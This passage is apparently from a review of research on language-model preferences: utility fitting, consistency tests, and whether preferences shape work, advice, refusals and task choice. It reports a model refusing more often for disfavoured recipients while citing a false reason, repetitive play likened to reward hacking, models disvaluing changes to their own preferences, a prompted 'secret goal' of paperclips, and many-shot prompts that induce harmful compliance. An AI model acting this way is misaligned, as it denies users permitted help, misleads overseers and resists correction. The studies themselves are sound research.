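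More capable models also had more similar utilities, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to their overlapping training text. Like people, GPT-4o discounted delayed money hyperbolically, so an extra month mattered less the further away it was. This can make choices inconsistent over time. Suppose an agent divides each sum by 1 + 0.2*n*, where *n* is the delay in months. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,100 in a month, because the later sum is worth only $917 to it. If both payments are a year further away, they are worth $294 and $306, so it prefers the larger one, but it switches to the smaller one once the year has passed. A utility function may fit such an agent's answers on any one day, but a vendor could still charge it for switching back and forth.

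### Looking for utility inside the network

A fitted utility function might only describe a model's answers, so the researchers looked for something corresponding to it inside the models. They used linear probes, simple formulas that add up a model's internal activity with fixed weights. Each model read descriptions of outcomes one at a time, and the researchers trained a probe to predict each outcome's μ and σ. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as utilities fitted directly to the answers.

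The network therefore holds information about how it will rank an outcome before it processes the alternative, so the rankings are less likely to arise only from comparing two pieces of text. But Hayden and Niv's objection to the monkey experiments applies here too, because activity that varies with choices may not cause them. A stronger test would alter the activity and check whether the choices changed as predicted, as experiments with electrical stimulation did in monkeys. Mazeika and colleagues suggest work on editing internal representations as a next step.

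### Indifference, gaps and exchange rates

Even the largest models sometimes picked the same letter regardless of which outcome it stood for. GPT-4o tended to pick "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it picked "A" in both orders. It took the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both when the sum was $1,000.

Mazeika and colleagues interpret always choosing the same letter as a model's way of expressing indifference when it has to choose. They therefore count it as a 50 per cent preference for each outcome, and the fitted utilities then predict held-out choices much better. This is good evidence that the habit does not mean the model's preferences are generally disorderly.

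However, the model might have a preferential gap rather than be indifferent, and the three sums are too far apart to tell which. If GPT-4o also answered "A" at $3,500, it would have no preference between the car and either sum, although it presumably prefers $3,500 to $3,000. Its preferences would then be incomplete, and averaging over the two orders would hide this by recording each case as an even split.

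The study's most widely repeated result concerns human lives. The researchers asked about different numbers of people from different countries and fitted a curve for each country:

U(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

They calculated from these curves that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They note that the model may deny any such preference if asked directly.

These exchange rates are sensitive to the slope of the curve, *a*. If two countries have the same slope, the rate between them is *e* raised to the power (difference in *b*)/*a*. A difference of 0.23 gives a rate of about 10 to 1 if *a* is 0.1, but only about 1.26 to 1 if *a* is 1. An extreme rate could therefore mean that the model strongly favors one group, or that its answers barely depend on how many people are involved.

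The utilities fitted to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed similar across seven languages, different wordings of the question, different labels, typing errors and long stretches of unrelated code. But every version made the model choose between two options, so these tests could not show whether other ways of reporting a preference would give different results.

### Whether the inconsistencies are only noise

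In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) criticise a basic assumption of the fitting method, that a model has one ranking and departs from it only by chance. They tested for strong stochastic transitivity, a stricter condition than the absence of cycles. Under this condition, an agent that chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, must choose x over z at least as often as it makes the more frequent of those two choices.

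A model might, for example, choose a lake over a park in 70 per cent of trials, the park over a museum in 80 per cent, and the lake over the museum in 60 per cent. Its majority choices form a consistent ranking, with the lake first and the museum last. But the lake is further above the museum than the park is, so the model should choose it over the museum in at least 80 per cent of trials, 20 percentage points more than it does.

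A changing ranking could explain these figures. They pass the test that Regenwetter and colleagues applied to people, since 0.7 + 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.9, which is below the limit of 1.

Chawla and colleagues tested seven open models on four sets of 50 items. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two American cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. The researchers varied the wording, order and labels. In nearly every combination of model and task, the average shortfall in consistency was larger than one noisy ranking would produce by chance. This remained true when the researchers analysed each wording and order separately.

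They claim that this rules out every random utility model, but their test assumes that every item is equally noisy. The model used by Mazeika and colleagues allows some outcomes to be noisier than others. Suppose that x has a μ of 1.1 and a σ of 3, y has a μ of 1 and a σ of 0.3, and z has a μ of 0 and a σ of 0.4. A language model with these values would choose x over y 51 per cent of the time, y over z 98 per cent of the time and x over z only 64 per cent of the time. These choices violate strong stochastic transitivity even though they come from a single noisy ranking.

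Cycles in a model's majority choices are harder to dismiss, because unequal noise cannot produce them. In the car dilemmas, GPT-OSS 20B more often chose to hit a male athlete than a male executive, and the executive than an old woman, but it strongly favoured hitting the old woman over the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues propose instead that a model contains several rankings, draws one at random with fixed odds for each answer, and follows it with some random error. They counted the rankings by giving more weight to those the model used often, so two rankings used equally often count as 2, while a 90-10 split counts as about 1.4. On the car dilemmas, the count was 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, 3.86 for GPT-OSS 20B and 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B. It was 2.57 for human answers pooled from many people.

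One proposed explanation for why models need several rankings is that they absorb the conflicting values of the millions of people who wrote their training text. This is plausible for moral dilemmas, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because some models also needed several rankings for questions with a correct answer. OLMo 3 7B needed an estimated 4.86 rankings for questions about city populations, probably because of patchy knowledge or different ways of guessing. The highest counts are also uncertain, because the method became less reliable in simulations with five rankings.

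A single ranking was enough to summarise Gemma 4 31B's choices on three of the four tasks, even though its answers also failed the test of stochastic transitivity. So a model's choices can depart from a single ranking by a statistically significant amount and still be easy to summarise with one.

### Choices between risky options

Choices about money are easier to check because some options are plainly better than others. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investments, each with a stated average return and standard deviation (a measure of risk). The models had to answer with one letter and could not reason first.

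A language model gives every possible next word or symbol a score, and converts these scores into probabilities. The odds of one letter against another are

P(A) / P(B) = *e*^((*u*_A − *u*_B)/τ)

where *u* is the score and τ, the temperature, controls how random the output is. For open models, the researchers could read the scores directly, so they didn't have to infer them from repeated answers. Within one question, the scores always rank the options in order. Cycles can arise only between questions, because a model may score the same investment differently when it appears beside a different rival.

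The models did very well on the simplest tests. All twelve favoured an investment with a higher return and lower risk than the alternative. To test transitivity, the researchers averaged over both orders and counted how often a model that preferred A to B and B to C also preferred A to C. Four models scored a perfect 1, and the lowest score in the results table was 0.857.

They also gave the models two identical investments, where a score of 1 means choosing each letter equally often and 0 means always choosing the same one. Finally, they added a third investment that was worse than both of the others and measured how much it changed the odds between them. A score of 1 means no change. The results for five of the models were:

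| Model | Identical options | Transitivity | Worse third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 |

Always choosing the same letter between identical investments is harmless. The sensitivity to a worse third option matters more. Gemma's score corresponds to the odds changing about fifteenfold. If they went from 4 to 1 up to 60 to 1, Gemma would still favour the same investment, but if they moved the other way, its choice could flip. Buchanan and Foster found that the models' rankings were fairly stable and that the strength of their preferences was not. (This condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives, and it differs from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence.)

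The models were all averse to risk, but to different degrees. To measure this, the researchers fitted the utility function

V = average return − β × (standard deviation² + average return²)

where a higher β means more caution. Consider an investment with a return of 10 per cent and a standard deviation of 30, and another with a return of 6 per cent and a standard deviation of 20. A model prefers the safer one if its β is above about 0.007. Ministral 3, with a β of 0.011, would take the safer investment, and Qwen 3 (14B), with 0.003, would take the riskier one.

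These preferences are easy to change. Buchanan and Foster trained the smaller Llama model to adopt chosen attitudes to risk, and its choices then matched those attitudes closely. Mazeika and colleagues trained the same model on the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. They also found that larger models gave lower utilities to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed. Omohundro's argument about goal protection would lead us to expect this. However, a model can state that it dislikes a change without resisting it, and Mazeika and colleagues report no sign that models resisted.

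### What reasoning changes

Models that reason in writing before they answer seem to be more consistent. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, wrote tests for each of the four von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions:

- Completeness: the model sees the same two options in both orders and must give the same answer.
- Transitivity: it compares all three pairs from a set of three options. In a moral example, the options are a lie that saves a life, a truth that leads to a death, and a silence that leads to a death.
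- Continuity: it chooses between $20 for certain and a lottery between $30 and $10, with the chance of $30 rising from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 5. It should switch from one to the other only once.
- Independence: it compares two options, then compares them again after the researchers have mixed the same third lottery into both.

In several model families, the models that reasoned first complied more often. The researchers made the two lottery tests easier by telling the models to maximise their money. A model that can work out averages can calculate that the lottery is worth more than $20 once the chance of $30 exceeds 50 per cent. These tests therefore show whether a model can consistently follow a goal it is given, and are weaker evidence of whether it has stable preferences of its own.

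The researchers also offered the models gambles without giving them a goal. For example, a model might choose between $20 for certain and a 40 per cent chance of $55, which is worth $22 on average. The small model Qwen3-4B almost always took the option with the higher average when it reasoned first. Most people are more cautious. Many models hardly responded to the difference in averages when they did not reason first.

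This orderly behaviour depended on the context. When the researchers told Qwen3-4B to pretend to feel even mild fear, it stopped gambling altogether. A model's answer also may not follow from its written reasoning. When Qwen3-8B had to choose between receiving $20 and $30, it wrote that an AI has no personal preferences and cannot receive money, and concluded that it should say it was indifferent, but then it chose the $30.

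### Choices and stated prices

People often choose one bet but put a higher price on another, and language models are inconsistent in a similar way. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a written description of what a person wanted from a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. They asked the models for the most, in dollars, that the person would pay for an item. They also showed the models two items with prices and asked how many dollars the second price would have to change by for the person to have no preference between them.

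The answers should agree. Suppose a model estimates that the person would pay $400 for a morning flight listed at $350 and $300 for an evening flight listed at $270. The person would gain $50 from the morning flight and $30 from the evening flight, so the evening flight would have to be $20 cheaper to be equally attractive. If the model's direct answer is that the evening flight could cost $15 more, its answers differ by $35 and imply choosing different flights.

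Each model answered each of 300 questions 15 times, so that the researchers could separate lasting contradictions from random variation. They divided the questions into nine groups and looked for the utilities that best explained all the answers in each group, without assuming which features of an item mattered. Five of the six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, contradicted themselves significantly in all nine groups, and the sixth, Qwen 3.6 27B, did so in four.

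The typical remaining error was 2 to 6 per cent of the listed prices for flights and apartments, and 19 to 45 per cent for hotels. Ford and colleagues caution against comparing the three, because they used a different pattern of questions for each. Qwen had the largest error for hotels but failed the test in the fewest groups, probably because its answers varied so much that the test could not rule out chance.

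Asking for prices gave significantly different results from asking for comparisons in 42 to 88 per cent of cases, depending on the model. The two methods clearly favoured different items in 2 to 13 per cent of cases, so the rankings usually matched even though the amounts often differed. The test assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the person whatever they buy, which is reasonable for a flight but less so for a year's rent. It also measures the models' estimates of someone else's preferences, and the researchers did not ask people the same questions.

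Tak and colleagues asked models for the lowest price at which they would sell everyday objects, such as a mug, and the highest price at which they would buy them. People usually ask more to sell something than they would pay for it, but all the models tested gave higher buying prices than selling prices on average. Reasoning did not remove the effect. A dealer could easily exploit this contradiction. If a model would sell a mug for $8 and buy it back for $10, the dealer could earn $2 each time they made both trades.

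### Why the results differ

These studies disagree partly because their options cover different ranges. Suppose the noise in a model's utilities has a standard deviation of 0.5 for every outcome. If two outcomes are 3 units apart, the model will almost never choose the worse one. If they are 0.1 units apart, it will choose the worse one 44 per cent of the time. A list that runs from a kayak to an asteroid strike contains many easy comparisons, so a model will look more consistent on it than on a list of similar jokes. Tversky used a narrow range, designing gambles that were hard to tell apart.

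Averaging also makes models look more consistent than they would in any single conversation. A model might choose a train over a bus in 90 per cent of trials when the train is option A, but in only 30 per cent when it is option B. The average is 60 per cent, so the fit ranks the train higher. But a vendor who wanted to sell bus tickets could list the bus first, and the model would choose it 70 per cent of the time. Averages are useful for finding out what a model tends to prefer, but they are little help in judging whether someone who controls the wording could exploit the model.

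The form of the answer matters because a letter gives much less information than an amount. A model that can rank two flights correctly, but can estimate only roughly how much better one is, would pass a test that asks for rankings and fail one that asks for prices.

The studies also use "completeness" to mean different things. Mazeika and colleagues measure how decisively a model chooses, Buchanan and Foster measure whether it replies with one of the permitted letters, and Tak and colleagues check whether it gives the same answer whichever option comes first. None of these measures would distinguish indifference from a preferential gap, so the experiments provide almost no evidence about the condition that Thornley thinks coherence arguments fail to support.

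### Whether predicting words rules out consistency

The philosopher Simon Goldstein has argued that language models can never be ideally rational, however capable they become. A language model chooses words by how likely they are to come next, and the most likely description of an action may not describe the most valuable action. He concludes that a model's preferences must be intransitive, which would leave it open to money pumps, and that its probabilities must be incoherent.

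He is right that the likeliest answer may not be the most valued one. Suppose people in a model's training text choose the seaside 60 per cent of the time and the mountains 40 per cent, but write "beach" in 35 per cent of cases and "coast" in 25. The likeliest single word is then "mountains", although most people chose the seaside. If the wording of the options changed from one question to the next, this could easily produce a cycle in the model's choices. Labelling each option with a single letter removes this particular problem.

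The claim that intransitivity is unavoidable is much harder to defend. If a predictor perfectly learned the choices of an agent that ranked 500 outcomes and always picked the higher one, it would give the letter of the higher-ranked outcome a probability of 1 on every question, and its choices would be as transitive as the agent's. Predicting words therefore does not force a model to be inconsistent. Training on human writing might make it inconsistent, because that writing combines the rankings of many people, just as a board's votes combine those of its members. But developers also train models with rewards, which makes the model's most likely answer the one that scored well rather than the one people would most often write.

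Random sampling limits how consistently a model can choose. At any temperature above zero, a model gives some probability to every word, so it will eventually choose the worse option. But this probability can be very small. At a temperature of 1, a difference of 20 between two words' scores makes the odds almost 500 million to one in favor of the word with the higher score. At a temperature of zero, the model always takes the word with the highest score.

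Four models had perfect transitivity scores in Buchanan and Foster's tests, which is also evidence against the idea that every test will find cycles, although these models may well have cycles among untested options. A system with limited computing power is unlikely to be consistent about every possible question. Goldstein's conclusion is therefore probably true of real language models, but the same reasoning applies equally to people and to other kinds of AI. He also suggests that exploitability could help people keep control of such systems, but this safeguard would be fragile because developers could train away any cycle that cost their customers money.

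## Experiments on whether language models act on their preferences

Suppose a language model reliably says that it would rather save sixty giant pandas than one cockroach. It might work harder when the pandas' survival depends on its work, or its answer might be unrelated to anything else it does. Experiments in which the model only picks a multiple-choice answer can't show which is true, because the model gives up nothing by answering. In 2025 and 2026, several groups of researchers therefore tested whether models' preferences affect their work, their advice and the tasks they choose.

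### Preferred outcomes as incentives

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models do better work for outcomes they prefer. They first repeated Mazeika and colleagues' procedure on seven recent models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The outcomes came from four domains: saving people of different religions, saving people from different countries, saving animals of different species, and enacting different political policies. They fitted a utility function for each model in each domain. These functions correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average, and the least accurate predicted 88.9 per cent.

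The rankings were mostly sensible. Models preferred saving more lives to saving fewer, and elephants to cockroaches. But Ackerman notes in *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, an online post about the study, that the models also valued people from sub-Saharan Africa much more highly than people from western Europe, which their developers presumably did not intend.

Zhou and Ackerman then offered the outcomes as prizes. In a typical trial, they told a model that it was entering an essay competition and that a sponsor would fund a project to save sixty giant pandas if its essay won. The model had to write 250 to 400 words on whether cities should give up street parking for bike lanes. The other tasks were writing the summary of a grant proposal, analysing what had caused an incident, and translating a Chinese passage into English. For each comparison, the model did the same task twice, once for a prize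 from the top third of its own ranking and once for a prize from the bottom third. Three other language models, which were not told the prizes, judged which entry was better or declared a tie.

If preferences worked as incentives, entries written for preferred prizes should have won clearly more than half of the contests that didn't end in a tie. They won 51.2 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6). More than half of the 8,400 contests were ties. No model showed a reliable effect on any task.

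This result would mean little if the models were unable to vary the quality of their work, or if the judges couldn't see the difference. Zhou and Ackerman therefore made three more comparisons with the same tasks and judges. They added an instruction to use "the maximum care and effort available", they called the model "world-class" instead of "skilled", and they offered a harmful prize, such as research into weapons that target ethnic groups, instead of no prize. The table gives the percentage of untied contests won by the entry named first:

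| Comparison | Essays | Grant summaries | Incident reports | Translations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred prize against dispreferred prize | 50.2 | 53.8 | 52.7 | 47.9 | 51.2 |
| Effort instruction against none | 84.0 | 80.6 | 80.7 | 61.8 | 76.8 |
| "World-class" against "skilled" | 74.4 | 60.8 | 55.1 | 54.4 | 61.2 |
| Harmful prize against no prize | 40.8 | 29.9 | 46.9 | 44.4 | 40.5 |

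The models could evidently vary the quality of their entries enough for the judges to notice. Their entries for preferred prizes were no better than those they had easily surpassed under the effort instruction, so they could have done better. Letting them reason before writing their essays made no difference. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 people produced no better work than a competition without a prize.

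The one exception was the pairs of prizes furthest apart in utility, where the entry for the preferred prize won 57.3 per cent of the time. Ackerman attributes this to the political policies. Models seem to have done worse work when the prize was a policy they ranked very low, but they did no better for a favourite policy than for an unspecified prize. This resembles the effect of harmful prizes, and training models to avoid harm could explain both.

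The effort instruction differs somewhat from an incentive, because a model that writes a longer essay when told to try harder may simply be following an instruction about what to write. The instruction made essays about 17 words longer on average and their vocabulary more unusual, and the judges tended to like both changes. The comparison shows that better entries were possible, but leaves open whether any motive could have produced them.

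Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the fitted utilities are not "desires" of the kind that move animals to act, and that preferences that look misaligned are therefore not necessarily a safety concern. They did not test the most advanced models. They also did not run the same competition with people, so nobody knows how much harder a person would work on an essay to save a panda than to save a cockroach.

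### Advice, refusals and accuracy

Preferences could also affect what a model tells its users. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, studied five unnamed leading models in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* The models compared 72 possible donation recipients in pairs and ranked 36 of them in a single list. The two methods gave nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92 (1 would mean identical orders).

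When a user asked which of two recipients to donate to, the models' advice closely matched their preferences, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. The models also recommended giving more of an imaginary $100,000 to the recipients they preferred. But asking a model where to donate is close to asking what it prefers. The researchers also described the decision as subjective to discourage refusals, which they acknowledge may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences.

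The models' refusals are more revealing, because nobody asked them to express a preference by refusing. All five models refused more often to give donation advice about recipients they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. A user who was refused would have no way of knowing that a request about a different organisation would probably have succeeded.

Slama and colleagues then tested whether the models performed better for recipients they preferred. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short passages and were told in the prompt that correct answers would help a user win money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no relationship. In the clearest case, accuracy rose from 88.9 per cent for the least preferred recipient to 89.5 per cent for the most preferred.

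The same model also avoided answering more often when it ranked the recipient low, and in those cases it was more likely to object that answering would be cheating. Whether answering was cheating did not depend on the recipient, so the model's stated reason was an unreliable explanation of why it refused.

The researchers found no significant differences on longer tasks, in which the models used tools to solve 53 general research problems and 16 hacking challenges. They compared only each model's five favourite and five least favourite recipients, and they warn that they had too little data to detect a small effect. They also kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, so the study does not show whether a model that planned at length would act on its preferences.

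### Reported motivation and what it predicts

Another way to study motivation is to ask a model how much it wants to do a task and check whether its answer predicts what it does. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rate their motivation for 1,305 small tasks on a scale from 0 to 100. The models tended to rate coding tasks highly and gave low ratings to tasks such as counting from one to a billion, although training to be helpful might have led them to rate every task highly. When the researchers repeated the question, the new ratings had an average correlation of 0.88 with the old ones.

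The models also rated each task for interest, challenge, value, mastery and fear. Interest, challenge and value tended to rise and fall together, and formed a measure of wanting to do the task. Mastery and fear formed a second measure, closer to feeling able to do it. Both measures helped predict the overall rating, but wanting to do the task mattered more.

In separate sessions, the researchers asked each model to choose one of two tasks and carry it out. Models tended to choose the task for which they had reported more motivation. When a model made the same choice twice, the chosen task's motivation rating was on average 12 points higher than the other's. However, the researchers stopped the output as soon as the model had chosen, so this part of the study measured only the models' choices.

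Nahum and colleagues had the models carry out the tasks in other sessions, and another language model graded the results on seven qualities, including completeness, creativity and apparent effort. The motivation that models reported beforehand correlated with overall performance at 0.33, with apparent effort at 0.31 and with answer length at 0.18. A correlation of 0.33 means that the motivation ratings accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in performance (0.33² ≈ 0.11). The researchers say this is similar to what psychologists find in people.

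These correlations are hard to interpret because they compare different tasks. A model can't count to a billion in one answer, and that alone could explain both why it reports low motivation for the task and why it does it badly. In the discussion of his post, Ackerman suggests that a model's rating of how much it likes a task may be a prediction of how well it will do. His experiment with Zhou avoids this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only the prize.

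Nahum and colleagues also held the task constant and added a sentence or two of encouragement or discouragement. Promising a $1,000 reward, for example, raised models' reported motivation and made them more likely to choose the task, but it did not reliably improve their work. In four of the five models, threatening to take money away affected both reported motivation and performance more than promising a reward did. This resembles loss aversion, people's tendency to care more about a loss than about an equal gain.

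Discouragement had the most consistent effects. Telling a model that a task was meaningless or too difficult lowered its reported motivation and led to shorter and worse answers. But one of these messages included the words "there is no point in trying hard", which a model trained to follow instructions might have taken as an instruction to put in less effort.

To compare the models with people, the researchers recruited 162 volunteers. Some estimated how motivated a typical person would be to do each of 60 tasks, and others estimated this for a typical AI system. The models' own ratings correlated at 0.47 with the estimates for people and 0.39 with the estimates for AI. For instance, the volunteers thought people would be keen to help at an animal shelter and AI systems would not, but the models rated their own motivation as high. This suggests that models talk about motivation in a fairly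 human way. It is weaker evidence that they have human motives, because the models learned from human writing and the volunteers only guessed what other people would want.

### The goals models choose for themselves

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared how language models and 175 people chose what to work on in a game about brewing potions. On each turn, a player picked one of six potions and guessed which ingredients to add, in order. The game then showed whether the guess was right. Some recipes needed two ingredients and others needed four, and some of the simpler recipes offered clues to harder ones. After 144 turns of free choice, there was a test on all the recipes. The human players didn't know it was coming and received nothing extra for learning recipes, so any effort they put into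 learning was largely for its own sake.

The researchers ran the game 50 times with each of five models. One of these, Centaur, had received extra training on data from psychology experiments so that it would imitate human choices. The researchers measured how varied each player's choices were by their entropy,

H = −Σ *p* ln *p*

where *p* is the share of turns spent on each potion. A player who always picked the same potion would score 0, one who split the turns evenly between two would score 0.69, and one who chose all six equally often would score 1.79. The average results were:

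| | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3 32B | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct during free play | 40% | 70% | 87% | 7% | 68% | 26% |
| Correct in the surprise test | 64% | 99% | 22% | 16% | 19% | 17% |
| Picked a two-ingredient potion | 61% | 62% | 93% | 62% | 88% | 63% |
| Picked the same potion again | 54% | 53% | 93% | 93% | 94% | 35% |
| Variety of choices (entropy) | 1.67 | 1.51 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 1.41 |

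GPT-5 typically found the recipe for one easy potion and kept making it. This explains why it did well during free play but badly in the test, where a player who knew only one of the six recipes would score about 17 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also kept choosing one potion, the first on the list in every run, but it rarely found the recipe. Most people tried several potions and, once they had learned the recipes, often went through them in turn as if to practise.

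Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to the human pattern. It explored, learned nearly every recipe and repeated itself about as often as people did. But its runs didn't reproduce the range of scores among people, some of whom learned almost everything and others very little. Each of the five models also differed more from the person most like it than people differed from each other.

Asking models to reason step by step made them more successful during free play but left GPT-5 as repetitive as before. Asking them to behave like the students in the original experiment did little to make their choices more human. The main conclusions held when the researchers replaced the potions with acrobatic moves or nonsense words, and when GPT-5.4 played the on-screen version of the game that people had used.

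These results fit Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a capable mind need not be curious in the way people are, although Gemini at least acted as if it were. Molinaro and colleagues compare the repetition to "reward hacking", in which a system finds an easy way to get good feedback without doing what its designers intended. GPT-5 may have treated each correct potion as a success and had no reason to look further. The game is therefore better evidence of what the models pursued than of how strongly they pursued it.

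### Making a model pay

Researchers who study animals often measure how much an animal wants something by making it harder or less pleasant to get. Keeling and colleagues adapted this method to language models in 2024, and Tagliabue and Dung built on their work in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025). Tagliabue and Dung first asked three Claude models hundreds of times what they would most like to talk about. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 often named consciousness.

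The models then explored a virtual building with four rooms, each containing 20 letters. One room held letters about the model's favourite topics, another held coding problems, a third held repetitive chores and the last held criticism and belittling remarks. Each model visited every room before it was free to choose. Under one set of rules the rooms were free, and under two others entering a room cost or earned coins once the model had read four letters:

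| Room | Price of entry | Payment for entry |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite topics | 20 | 2 |
| Coding problems | 10 | 10 |
| Repetitive chores | 10 | 10 |
| Criticism | 2 | 20 |

When the rooms charged for entry, a model started with 200 coins, enough for ten visits to its favourite room, where it could read about what it liked, or a hundred visits to the room where it was criticised. When the rooms paid the model to enter, it started with no coins and could earn ten times as much by visiting the room with the criticism as by visiting its favourite.

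Tagliabue and Dung found reliable correlations between what the models said they preferred and where they went, though the match was closer for some models and rules than for others. This is better evidence of motivation than a choice between two letters, because the models had to act on a preference repeatedly and sometimes despite a penalty.

The models gave up little to follow their preferences, though. The coins could only be spent on rooms, so a model that spent them on its favourite topics gave up only visits to rooms it liked less. It could also have paid 20 coins once and stayed to read all 20 letters. In the other version, the coins a model turned down bought nothing. A harder test would let the model spend the coins on something else it valued, or set up the choice so that following its preferences meant failing at a task its user had set.

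Other trade-offs have produced less orderly results. Slama and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Mikaelson and colleagues, who gave models trade-offs that only an AI would face and found that most of the models lacked a unified set of preferences. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared one-off decisions designed to measure preferences with moves in strategic games. Models seemed to care more about their partner's payoff in the one-off decisions than in the games. Every model also seemed to care a good deal about the environment in the one-off decisions, but much less in the games. But a move in a game also depends on what a player expects others to do, so a model that plays badly may look more selfish than it is.

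### Why preferences might not affect performance

The models may not have believed in Zhou and Ackerman's prizes, which could explain why the prizes had no effect. A commenter on Ackerman's post thought the models could probably tell that the competition was fake. Ackerman replied that harmful prizes had changed the models' work even though those prizes appeared in the same kind of prompt. He added that when models reasoned in writing, they seemed to take the competition seriously much more often than they doubted it. His second point is stronger, because a model trained to avoid anything connected with biological weapons might write a worse essay whenever a prompt mentions them, whether or not it believes the sponsor is real.

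Training could also have overridden the preferences. Developers train models to do good work for whoever asks, and Slama and colleagues suggest that this may leave little room for anything else to affect performance. This would explain why Zhou and Ackerman's strongly worded instruction to try hard did not raise scores on standard tests of science, mathematics and programming. It can't fully explain the results on the writing tasks, where models did better work when told to. But the models may have learned to adjust the quality of their work to the user's instructions but not to who benefits. A professional translator might work equally well for clients she likes and dislikes, although her preferences would still affect which jobs she accepted.

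The models might instead have motives too weak for these experiments to detect. Zhou and Ackerman's confidence interval includes a small advantage, and the most affected model in Slama and colleagues' reading test gained less than one percentage point. But if weak motives were the explanation, larger differences in utility should have had larger effects. Zhou and Ackerman found no such trend, except that the models did poorer work for policies they ranked very low.

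Finally, the rankings may not reflect motives. A model could learn from human writing that pandas are more appealing than cockroaches and answer accordingly, just as it could rank cities by population without wanting any of them to grow. Slama and colleagues think such associations probably explain their own results. This would account for orderly rankings that don't affect performance. The same associations could also influence advice, refusals and the choice between tasks, because in each case the model has to respond to the options themselves, whereas pandas are irrelevant to what it has to write in an essay about bike lanes.

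Even people's general attitudes are a poor guide to what they will do in a particular case. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* notes that broad personality traits predict specific human behaviour only weakly, and that questions about a person's intention to do a specific thing predict it much better. If the same holds for language models, a model's ranking of charities should predict its advice about donations better than it predicts its accuracy in a reading test, and Slama and colleagues found that it did.

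These explanations have different consequences for safety. If training to be helpful is suppressing real preferences, they could reappear in a model with less of that training or when its instructions are vague. If the rankings are only associations, there may be no hidden goal, but the rankings can still do harm. A model that values people differently by nationality might write equally good essays for all of them and still advise a charity to spend its money on those it ranks highest.

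## What training and model internals show about humanlike character

Language models learn from human writing before anyone trains them to be useful, so they may have picked up human character along with human language. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that they have. On their account, an AI assistant often behaves like a person because the underlying model is playing a character, and it learned most of the characters it can play from human text. All three work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They credit the idea to earlier writers, including Shanahan, who described chatbots as playing roles.

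### How a model comes to play one character

During pre-training, a model learns to predict how a document continues. Documents are full of people, whose actions depend on what they want and believe. Marks and colleagues describe a story in which Linda asks a former coworker, David, to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. The pre-trained version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had David protect his own ambitions and give her a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model had to keep track of what each of them wanted. A character that a model has learned to simulate is called a persona, and pre-training produces many of them.

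A developer can turn such a model into a crude assistant by giving it a document formatted as a conversation between a user and an "Assistant" and letting it write the Assistant's lines. At this stage the Assistant could be almost any character. In the next phase, called post-training, developers reward good answers and discourage bad ones. Each example works as evidence about who the Assistant is, making characters who would have given the rewarded answer more likely and others less likely.

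This leaves a range of possible characters, and a user can still shift that range. If a prompt contains dozens of invented exchanges in which the Assistant helps with harmful requests, those exchanges are strong evidence that this Assistant will help with anything. That would explain why such prompts often work. Marks and colleagues recommend predicting what an AI assistant will do by asking what the Assistant, as a character, would do.

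### Humanlike behaviour that nobody asked for

When a user asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expresses panic while playing Pokémon, and it seems to reason worse when it does. Developers would have no obvious reason to train a model to do either.

Some of the characters that models imitate from their training text are fictional machines. Researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a sentence about not revealing its secret goal, then had the model continue. It wrote that the goal was making paperclips. Its training probably never rewarded an interest in paperclips, but they are the stock example in writing about AI takeover.

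These are anecdotes, chosen because the theory explains them well. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), another Anthropic study, reports a more systematic comparison. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 choose between 64 activities in all 4,032 ordered pairs, then turned the choices into Elo scores, the system used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583.

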